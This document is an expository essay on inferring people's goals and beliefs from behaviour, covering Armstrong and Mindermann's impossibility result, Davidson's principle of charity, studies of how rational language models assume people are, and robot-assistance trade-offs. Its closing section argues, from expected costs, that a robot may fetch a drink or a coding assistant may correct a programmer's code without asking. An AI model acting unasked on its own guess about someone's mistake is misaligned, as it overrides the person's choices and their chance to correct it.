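Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who measured how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the robot follows, the person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which that policy falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

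A planner that ignores the person's goals seems absurd, and one would expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They construct three "degenerate" pairs from the policy alone, and a further pair by reversing the true one. The table applies them to someone who wants tea and goes to the cupboard, where the tea is:

| What the person wants | How they plan | What the trip to the cupboard is |
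|---|---|---|
| Nothing | They follow their policy whatever they want | A movement with no purpose |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | They take the action with the highest immediate reward | A complete success |
| To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | They take the action with the lowest immediate reward | A complete failure |
| The opposite of what they really want | They do what they really would do if they wanted the opposite | A failed attempt to avoid tea |

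The reversed pair produces the same behaviour because two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p as the one that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, the same policy. If Alice has cured patients for twenty years, she may be a competent doctor who wants to cure them, or she may want to kill them but consistently choose actions that defeat that goal.

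A robot that believed the explanation in the first row would have no reason to help. One that believed the second would help the person repeat all their mistakes, because that explanation counts none of their actions as mistakes. A robot that believed either of the last two would work against the person.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates something. They then argue as follows:

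1. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") produces it.
2. Other short instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, one can define a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.
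4. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a pair and its reverse have nearly the same length.

These steps are theorems, but only for a programming language that Armstrong and Mindermann call "c-reasonable", meaning that the short instructions never add more than c bits. They leave how small c has to be to intuition. They admit that the result fails in some languages, such as one where the program for the true pair is just "0" and the program for every other pair is enormous. No agreed definition excludes such languages, but the designer of this one would have to know what the person wanted before the observer began. In ordinary languages, the instructions are a loop, a comparison and a change of sign, so the assumption seems safe.

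Even a small difference in length can matter a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit. A pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But the two minus signs don't show which pair is reversed, because which pair has them depends on whether the numbers stand for rewards or penalties. If an engineer scores options by penalties, a program that picks the lowest number describes a sensible person. If the observer takes those numbers for rewards, the same program describes someone who always picks what they want least.

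Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it fits human judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong. The remaining step is their conjecture that any reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove it without a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the original problem. One of their arguments is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy also contains these details, since it includes what people would pay. A reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones only if it contains information that the policy lacks.

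Armstrong and Mindermann think that which pairing of goals and rationality counts as reasonable depends on who is judging. They cite evidence that judgements about rationality differ between cultures and between people, and that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions. Anyone who selects one pairing as reasonable would therefore have to record whose judgement they followed.

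This doesn't show that the extra information is large. If there were a million reasonable pairs, about 20 bits would pick one out. Each would then be a million times less likely than a pair without those bits, but together they would be about as likely as that pair. If Alice wanted to cure her patients in nearly all of them, Bob wouldn't need to choose between them. The conjecture is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Without it, simplicity might not favour the degenerate pairs over the reasonable ones, but it still wouldn't rule out the degenerate ones, and the reversed pair would be as hard to exclude as before.

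Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it remains when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the explanation that the person wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the explanation that they want exactly what they do. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then build another by using one degenerate explanation in some situations and a different one in the rest.

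### What more evidence can settle

If the person is noisily rational and has correct beliefs, watching them in more than one environment helps to identify their rewards. Rawat and Rust explain why one environment isn't enough. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities. They cite a 2021 proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition functions determine the rewards up to a constant. If the person's beliefs might be wrong, however, each of the 30 combinations of state and action adds nine unknown transition probabilities, or 270 in all. If their planner is also unknown, no number of environments is sure to be enough, because a degenerate pair of planner and rewards can reproduce the person's behaviour in every environment.

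Tasks with known goals are more useful. Suppose someone goes to the cupboard when asked to fetch tea and to the drawer when asked to fetch coffee. Their planner evidently responds to their goal, so it can't be the one that ignores it. In the Lunar Lander study, researchers used known goals to infer what players believed about the controls. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that similarly inferred how each professional tennis player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning the game. This required assuming that professionals want to win, which is reasonable but is still an assumption about the players' minds. If a player had taken a bribe to lose, researchers using this method would infer that he had strange beliefs about serving.

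An observer can also take a person's beliefs as given and infer their values. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. They scale the losses so that treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a real heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The doctor should then treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If every case is clear-cut, all sensible doctors make the same decisions, and c could be anything between 0 and 1. If some cases are uncertain, the observer can estimate c from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

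Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to

1 / (d × ε)

where d is how densely the cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, and the observer learns slowly if borderline cases are rare. It is a surprising result, because other researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to infer.

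But Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor starts treating patients when the real probability of a heart attack reaches 20%. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she considers missing a heart attack four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If she thinks the probability is 40%, she considers missing a heart attack only one and a half times as bad. The method can allow for some irrationality, such as a doctor ignoring part of the patient's record, but only if the observer knows which part she ignores or can suitably limit the possibilities.

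In some cases an observer might look inside the decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player holding a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Her opponent is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites but, paired with different beliefs, they lead to the same call. If the observer could read the procedure she follows, it might see whether she relied on the cards or on her opponent's manner. But it would have to know what each part of the procedure represented, which is hard to establish for a program and harder for a brain.

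Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong, so they must share such assumptions. Researchers can at least state theirs, as Lang and Forré do when they model what raters believe. Stated assumptions can still be false, but others can then work out how much harm that would do, as Skalse and Abate do for the standard models of behaviour.

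### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer can't always predict what an agent will do next, even under generous assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that always takes the action it expects to be best according to its own model of the world. The observer can measure what the system is trying to achieve. The system is also "grounded" in the environment where the observer has watched it, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there. The observer doesn't know the rest of the system's world model and has to predict what the system will do when something changes.

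In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The observer can work out what the AI expects for the 40% whose blood pressure would have been good anyway. For the other 60%, the AI might expect either treatment to work for everyone or for no one:

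| | Lowest success rate the AI might expect | Highest success rate the AI might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 40% | 100% |
| Treatment B | 20% | 80% |

The AI could therefore think that A is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, so the observer can't tell which it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that when their formula can't rule out a decision, there are two world models that fit everything the observer has seen and lead to different choices. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had good blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, A would have been the only possible choice. So an observer can best predict an agent when the new environment resembles situations that were common in the old one.

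Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, A could be 55 points worse or 88 points better. An observer can rule out nothing from the AI's past behaviour if the AI knows that something has changed the patients' blood pressure but not how, or if it pursues a goal with no known connection to the one the observer measures.

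Some of an agent's beliefs never show in its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would have turned out equally well had that person belonged to another group. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person in another group, so an AI's behaviour is always compatible with it believing that its decisions are fair.

Richens and colleagues could recover far more of an agent's world model because they chose the goals it had to pursue, while this observer only watches. But they caution that recovering a world model this way doesn't show whether the agent uses it to plan.

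### Interpreting a stranger

Asking the person does not solve the problem by itself, because in the framework of planners and reward functions an answer is just another action. Someone who says they want tea may want coffee and have a planner that makes them say tea. To learn from the answer, the robot has to know what the person's words mean and assume that people mostly say what they think.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody can work out what a speaker's words mean without also working out what the speaker believes. Ketches and yawls are similar sailing boats whose rear masts are in different places. A ketch sails past, and your friend calls it a yawl. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use "yawl" for the boats that you call ketches. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. Meaning and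 belief jointly determine which sentences he accepts, much as the chance of rain and how bad it would be to get wet jointly determine whether someone takes an umbrella.

Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a complete stranger, whose words and beliefs are both unknown. His answer is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the two of them agree about most things, and looks for a translation that makes most of what the stranger accepts true in the interpreter's opinion. The philosopher Piers Rawling divides the principle into two assumptions, that the stranger is largely rational and that the stranger has largely true beliefs, at least about their immediate surroundings.

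As a rule for a robot, this comes close to the shared-belief assumption. The robot can judge what is true only by its own picture of the world, so it would assume the person shares that picture. If Bob applied the rule to each fact separately, he would assume that Alice knew about the allergy, and with the numbers used earlier he would put the probability that she meant harm at 45%. Charity would even lead Bob to prefer the explanation that she meant harm, because a poisoner who knows about the allergy and prescribes penicillin is rational and has only true beliefs, while a well-meaning doctor who prescribes it in ignorance has a false one.

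Davidson's defence is that an interpreter can't identify any particular belief as mistaken until they have matched most of the stranger's sentences with their own, so "we must count them right in most matters". The same applies to a robot watching someone in a kitchen. If the person might be wrong about what cupboards are, how doors work and whether tea is a drink, their walk to the cupboard could serve any goal.

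His principle is also less strict than the shared-belief assumption. It requires agreement on most things, and he explicitly allows for errors that the interpreter can explain. Alice and Bob agree that Charlie has an ear infection, that antibiotics treat infections and that a pharmacist will act on what Alice writes. Because they agree on so much, Bob can recognise her prescription as a probable mistake about one thing. But Bob can't work out from charity alone which mistakes to expect, only that they should have an explanation.

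Richard Grandy's principle of humanity gives more guidance. Philosophers usually trace it to his paper *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). According to Wikipedia's *Richard Grandy*, the interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to reality, and that the speaker has the attitudes the interpreter would have in the same circumstances. A robot that follows this principle works out what it would believe if it had seen only what the person has seen. Robots that keep a record of a person's view already do this.

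If Bob knows that Alice hasn't opened Charlie's chart, the principle gives him the right answer, because in her place he wouldn't know about the allergy either. The case is harder if she read the chart that morning. Under a strict version of the principle, Bob must assume that she knows about the allergy, and the probability that she meant harm is again 45%. But Bob sometimes overlooks or forgets things himself. If he allows a chance of only one in a thousand that she missed or forgot the note about the allergy, the probability that she didn't have it in mind is 77%, and the probability that she meant harm falls to 10%.

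Humanity also excludes most of the degenerate explanations, because it covers desires as well as beliefs. In Alice's place, Bob would want Charlie to get well, rather than want nothing or care about writing one particular word at one particular moment. A robot has no desires to consult, so its designers have to tell it what people in a given situation usually want. It may then misread anyone who wants something unusual. *A New Approach to Charity* describes a similar danger in interpreting other people's arguments. Readers who make a writer from another culture sound sensible by the readers' standards may attribute their own opinions to the writer.

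In Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer predicts something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description is useful if it helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not the bear has that belief. If two descriptions predict all of someone's behaviour equally well, as with the two umbrella users when only the bother varies, the stance gives the observer no reason to prefer either.

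In the penicillin case, taking the stance leads Bob to consider what Alice will do next. An ignorant doctor who wants to cure Charlie will cancel the prescription when she hears about the allergy, while a poisoner will look for an excuse to keep it. Assuming that Alice is rational also rules out the possibility that she tries to kill her patients and always cures them by mistake. It doesn't rule out the possibility that she wants to do whatever she does, since she would then succeed every time. But Bob can't use that description to predict anything, because he would have to know what she was going to do before he could say what she wanted.

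## How much rationality people and language models credit to others

Davidson and Dennett describe how an interpreter should treat other people. Psychologists have studied how people actually interpret one another, and their findings matter for robots for two reasons. First, researchers often test an observer model, such as Bayesian theory of mind, by comparing its conclusions with those of human onlookers, so a robot can pass the test by sharing the onlookers' mistakes. Second, some robots now use language models to predict what a person will do, and these models learn from text that people wrote and answers that people rated.

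### Expecting efficient action

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier. The infants then looked longer when the small circle jumped again than when it went straight across, even though they had already seen the jump many times. Psychologists usually interpret longer looking as surprise. Other infants had first seen the same jump when the barrier was out of the way and jumping served no purpose, and they did not look longer at the jump.

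Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants expect an agent to reach its goal as efficiently as the situation allows. In their account, an infant needs to consider only the goal, the action and the actual situation, not the agent's beliefs about it. This is the simplest form of the shared-belief assumption, and it works here because nothing in the animation is hidden from the circle.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) studied how adults infer preferences from choices, in an experiment that Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) later adapted for language models in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. Participants ranked 47 choices that someone had made between sets of candies by how strongly each one suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X. Taking X instead of two other candies, for example, is stronger evidence than taking X instead of one. The participants'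 rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of an observer that assumes noisy rationality and applies Bayes' rule. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlation was 0.93 at best.

This is good evidence that people reason backwards from choices to preferences, but a ranking reveals little about how reliable they think the chooser is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every candy is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. If the chooser is less reliable (β = 1), choosing X over one other candy raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 50% to 69%, and choosing it over two others raises it to 73%. If the chooser is more reliable (β = 3), the figures are 75% and 80%. Both values of β give the same ranking, so the ranking can't show which one people have in mind.

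People sometimes explain an action as a habit, which a person repeats because it had good results in the past, rather than as the result of a plan. In the experiments in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016), people's judgements of others changed with factors that affect whether someone acts from habit or from a plan. An onlooker who knows that the tea has always been in the cupboard can therefore explain a trip there without supposing that the person thought about it. Few of the robots described so far could explain the trip as a habit.

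### Projecting one's own knowledge

Birch and Bloom (2007) tested whether adults can set aside what they know when they predict what someone else will do. In their story, a girl puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in the room, and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that the girl would look first in each container.

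Some participants knew only that the violin was in a different container, while others knew that it was in the red one. The girl's beliefs were the same in both cases, but the second group rated her 11 percentage points more likely to look in the red container. Psychologists call this effect the curse of knowledge. Participants had a plausible reason for their answer, because the red container stood in the violin's old spot and the girl might return there. The effect disappeared when the violin was in a container that stood somewhere else.

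Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven experiments with large samples and found the same bias, but considerably smaller than Birch and Bloom had reported. Even the original effect was small compared with the error of a robot that assumes others share its beliefs. Such a robot would be almost certain that the girl would look first in the red container, because someone who knew the truth would look there.

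People do worse when they have to act on what another person knows. In the director task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues developed, a participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves. Some compartments are closed on the director's side. The director asks for the small candle. The participant can see three candles, but the smallest is in a closed compartment, so the director must mean the smaller of the other two. Participants often looked at the hidden candle first, and sometimes reached for it.

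These participants could see which compartments were closed but failed to use that information in time. This may be why the bias is small when people calmly write down probabilities and larger when they follow an instruction. A robot can easily keep a separate record of what a person can see and consult it every time, so human onlookers are a poor standard for this skill.

### Predicting choices between gambles

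Liu and colleagues used two tasks to examine language models' assumptions about people. In the first, they asked five models which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 problems. They took these from a collection in which at least 15 people had faced each problem, keeping those where people knew the probabilities and received feedback.

They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with a simple rule, which is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For instance, a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so someone who follows the rule will always prefer it to a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

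When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions had these correlations:

| | With maximising expected value | With people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's real choices | 0.48 | |

The more capable models generally predicted that people would follow the rule more closely, and all five overestimated how closely people follow it. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions matched both the rule and people's behaviour less well, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what the human participants had done.

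The pattern was similar, if slightly weaker, when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each gamble. This is arguably a fairer comparison, because when a model reasoned step by step about the original question, it gave the same answer every time and so in effect predicted that everyone would choose alike, while real groups split. The pattern also appeared when the researchers told the model to make the choice itself, and GPT-4o's choices then had a correlation of 0.90 with the rule.

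However, "rational" has a narrow meaning here. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $12 may dislike risk and be acting on that preference without error. Liu and colleagues mainly found that the models expect people to care only about the average payoff.

A robot with the same expectation would misread cautious people. If it saw someone refuse the gamble, it could treat the refusal as a slip, or it could infer that the person thinks the chance of winning is below 42%, since 5 is 42% of 12. With the second reading, it would mistake an ordinary wish to avoid risk for a false belief, and might try to correct someone who already knows the odds. This is the reverse of its error in the tea and coffee example, where it mistook a false belief for an unusual wish.

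### Matching judgements and missing behaviour

In their second task, Liu and colleagues gave the models the 47 candy choices in pairs, because GPT-4-Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. For electric shocks it was 0.87, still higher than GPT-4o's correlation with any of the rational models. So where people's inferences differ from those models, GPT-4o's tend to differ in the same direction.

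GPT-4o can therefore interpret people's choices almost exactly as other people do and still predict poorly what people will choose. The candy task compares the model's interpretations with people's interpretations, while the gambling task compares its predictions with people's actual choices. If people credit one another with more rationality than they have, a model that judges as they do will mispredict how they act.

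There is some independent evidence that people make this mistake. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Faro and Rottenstreich asked people to predict others' choices between gambles. Participants correctly predicted when others would seek or avoid risk but underestimated how strongly, so their predictions were closer to the expected-value rule than real choices are.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The candy choices involve no chance, so an observer could without contradiction expect people to choose sensibly between candies and cautiously between gambles. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict the same 9,831 gambles, so nobody knows whether people's predictions would be as far off as GPT-4o's.

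If the explanation is right, people can't easily detect the error by looking at a model's output. A developer who asks people whether a simulated person seems realistic is measuring agreement with their expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may strengthen those expectations further, and they propose building separate models of how people behave and how people expect others to behave. A robot would need the first to work out what a person wants from their actions, and the second to predict how that person will interpret the robot's movements.

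### Tests of newer models

Those five models are now old. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the violin story to OpenAI's GPT-5 in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 put the probability that the girl would look in the blue container at about 100%, wherever the violin was, so it showed no curse of knowledge.

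Yongsatianchot then asked GPT-5 to predict how average participants would answer. It predicted that they would give the blue container 80–85%, whereas Birch and Bloom's participants had given it 59–71%. GPT-5 therefore predicted some error, but less than people actually made. In 15–21% of cases, its reasoning mentioned the right cause, that participants' own knowledge would affect their answers. More often it attributed the error to the girl, who might confuse the containers' positions. It also frequently cited research in which 80–90% of people choose the original container, but those experiments typically used only two containers. This is a single task with a small human comparison group, but it does test how much rationality a model credits to people.

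In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on records of economic games and personality questionnaires. When predicting a player's next move from earlier ones, the best model was off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model at filling in a missing questionnaire answer from all the person's other answers was right 49% of the time.

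The leading general-purpose models' predictions also varied too little, with a standard deviation only 53–70% of that of people's real answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) had reported a similar result for older models in nine experiments on business decisions. Those models usually reproduced the direction of an effect, such as the tendency to order too little of a high-profit product, but not the variety of people's answers.

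If a robot expects too little variety in what people do, the effect is much like setting β too high. The robot gives too little probability to anything the typical person wouldn't do, and then draws too strong a conclusion when someone does it. Expecting too little variety still differs from expecting too much rationality, because a model could predict that everyone will make the same mistake.

### Guessing what others will guess

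Beauty-contest games directly test how much reasoning a player expects of others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, often two thirds. With two thirds, if the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so 33 is a good guess. If they have all worked that out, 22 is better. Players who follow this reasoning to its end choose 0.

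Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five language models play 16 versions of the game that people had played in earlier experiments. They described the opponents to each model and collected 50 guesses per version. The models mostly guessed lower than people had, and the researchers concluded that models see their opponents as more sophisticated than people do.

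But a low guess isn't necessarily a mistake. The winning number is a fraction of the average, so anyone who predicts the others correctly will guess below their average. A better test is to compare the models' guesses with the number that would have won against the real players:

| Opponents and fraction | Opponents' average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
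|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, one half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Game theorists, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

In these three versions, only Gemini and Llama consistently guessed too low, as if they overestimated how far their opponents would reason. GPT-4o guessed too high in two of the three, and made its largest error against the game theorists, whom it underestimated. The instructions also told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills. A guess against students, for example, may therefore show how the model thinks a student would play rather than how it expects the other students to play.

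Huang and colleagues also had models play the game against records of human play. The best won 17% of their sessions, but this doesn't show whether they lost by overestimating or underestimating people.

People, in turn, expected language models to be rational and cooperative opponents in a laboratory game with a £3 prize, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). Someone who credits a robot with more sense than it has will be slow to suspect that it has misunderstood them.

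### What models choose for themselves

Other recent studies examine models' own choices. They are weaker evidence about how models represent people, because a model can choose one way and predict that people will choose another, as GPT-5 did with the violin.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three choices between gambles. The leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with maximising expected value, while people's was 0.14. No leading model's correlation with people exceeded 0.42. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to maximise expected value, which exaggerates the contrast. By comparing related open models, they traced the difference between reasoning and conversational models mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of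 Rationality*, also found that letting a model reason before it answers moves it towards maximising expected value.

Outside gambling, the results are less consistent. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product. Describing the purchase as a treat made every model choose the premium product more often, as it does with people. In theory, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models playing simple strategic games departed from the theoretical solution in the same ways as people, but to a greater degree. A robot's designer therefore can't correct for the models' tendencies by assuming that the models are always too rational.

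### A language model as the robot's model of the person

A robot can use a language model to supply the likelihood in Bayes' rule, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot each have a flat picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot considers four pictures that the person might have and starts by giving each a probability of 25%. It updates these probabilities by comparing the person's moves with those the language model lists for each picture. The language model then chooses an intermediate goal for the robot, and then a move. An ordinary program checks whether the move is physically possible. If it isn't, the program returns the reason and the language model tries again.

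The person can also talk to the robot, which uses what they say in both its inference and its plan. The researchers used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to keep delays and costs down.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot in random order. One version used the full method, one left out the inference about the person's view of the world, and one used a policy trained on the task by reinforcement learning. Before the experiment, participants' average score on a trust questionnaire was 68.6.

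| Robot | Average number of steps | Participants who finished | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 | 57.1 |

The reinforcement-learning figure includes four attempts that participants abandoned in frustration. With only five participants, the difference between the two language-model versions could easily be due to chance. The robot assigned a higher probability to the right picture after each update, but it made only two updates per task.

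The third robot used a reinforcement-learning policy. In simulation, two such policies working together finished every time, in five steps on average, while two language-model planners finished only 60% of the time. With people, the language-model planner did better than the policy. The policy had practised only with a partner that was learning alongside it, so it had probably come to rely on that partner's way of playing. This resembles the shared-belief assumption, except that the robot made an assumption about the person's habits rather than their view of the world.

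The trial measured only whether the robot inferred the right picture, so it is unclear how well the language model's lists match what people do. If the lists contain mostly efficient moves, as the results with gambles suggest they might, one clumsy move could count as evidence for the wrong picture. The method also infers only goals. Both partners see every piece on the table, so the person has little chance of holding a false belief. To detect one, the robot would need a separate list of moves for every combination of goal and belief.

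### Training on human decisions

A more direct remedy is to train the model on what people do instead of what they write. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of participants who weren't in its training data better than existing cognitive models did.

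This kind of training works on familiar tasks. Liu and colleagues report that Binz and Schulz had earlier trained a language model on the same collection of gambles, and that it predicted people's choices about as well as machine-learning models that other researchers had fitted to those choices.

In an independent test by Huang and colleagues, Centaur came second of 20 at matching the overall distribution of people's answers but 18th at predicting individuals. Its predictions had 93% of the spread of people's real answers, far more than those of the leading general-purpose models.

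Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, and the model has no information about who prefers which. A model that always predicts A is right 70% of the time but predicts no variation. A model that predicts A 70% of the time and B 30% matches the distribution, but is right about individuals only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A robot can avoid this trade-off by using the model's probabilities directly, since Bayes' rule uses the probability of an action, not a single guess.

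A model that predicts the distribution of people's answers well may still predict individuals poorly. Huang and colleagues trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers. The models' match to the distribution of answers improved by 46–63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4–12%. So training on human decisions can largely correct how a model predicts people in general, at least in tasks like those it was trained on, but a robot at home has to predict one particular person.

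In psychology experiments, unlike in a kitchen, researchers also usually set the goal and explain the rules. A model trained on these experiments can learn how people pursue an assigned goal, much as Reddy and colleagues' algorithm learned from games with a known landing site. The robot would still have to generate the possible goals and beliefs itself, then use the model to predict how the person would act on each.

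## What the robot should do when it thinks the person is mistaken

Suppose someone has swapped the tea and the coffee, and a person is walking to the cupboard, where the coffee now is. The robot is 80% sure that they want tea and missed the swap. Otherwise, they know about the swap and want coffee. The robot could ask them, tell them about the swap, change what they see, replace their action by fetching the tea itself, or defer to them and do nothing. These choices depend on different inferences:

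| Choice | What the robot must have right | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which drink they want | That the answer is worth an interruption | They lose a few seconds |
| Tell them the tea is in the drawer | Where the tea is | They look in the wrong place |
| Change what they see, such as by lighting up the drawer | Where the tea is, and how they will interpret the light | They may form a new false belief |
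| Fetch the tea | Where the tea is, and that they want it | They get a drink they don't want |
| Defer | That they are right, or that their mistake is cheap | They make the mistake |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that going to the wrong place costs the person 30 seconds, getting the wrong drink costs them 60, and answering a question costs them 5. Deferring then costs 0.8 × 30 = 24 seconds on average, fetching the tea costs 0.2 × 60 = 12, and asking costs 5. More generally, let p be the probability that the person is mistaken, M the cost of the mistake, W the cost of unwanted help and c the cost of a question. Asking beats acting when

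c < (1 − p) × W

and beats deferring when c < p × M. With these costs, the robot would have to be more than 92% sure before fetching the tea was better than asking. But if the person is on the phone and a question would cost them 15 seconds, the robot should fetch the tea even at 80%.

Telling the person about the swap takes no longer than asking and leaves the choice to them, since someone who wants coffee can ignore the remark. But the robot's own information may be outdated, so it is often best to phrase the remark as a question. If the robot says, "Did you know that someone swapped the tea and the coffee?", the person can reply that they have already swapped them back.

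### Asking and staying silent

The calculation assumes that people always answer correctly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse a robot that tries to increase what people are able to achieve, without inferring their goals. In one example, the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The robot obeys an order only after the person has confirmed it a set number of times, and starts again if they contradict themselves. The person ends up with the wrong result 10% of the time without confirmation, 1.2% of the time with one confirmation and 0.14% with two. Each confirmation takes time, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the robot does best to ask for one.

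Repeating the question works here because the errors are independent slips, but it wouldn't correct a false belief. If Bob only asked Alice whether she was sure she wanted penicillin, she would say yes every time.

Questions can also take up far more than a few seconds of a person's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meyer and colleagues, in which programmers took 10–15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30–60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Suppose a coding assistant is 80% sure that a programmer has made a mistake, and an unwanted correction would take an hour to undo. Correcting the code without asking would waste 12 minutes on average, about as much as a question during a bug fix and much less than one during architecture work.

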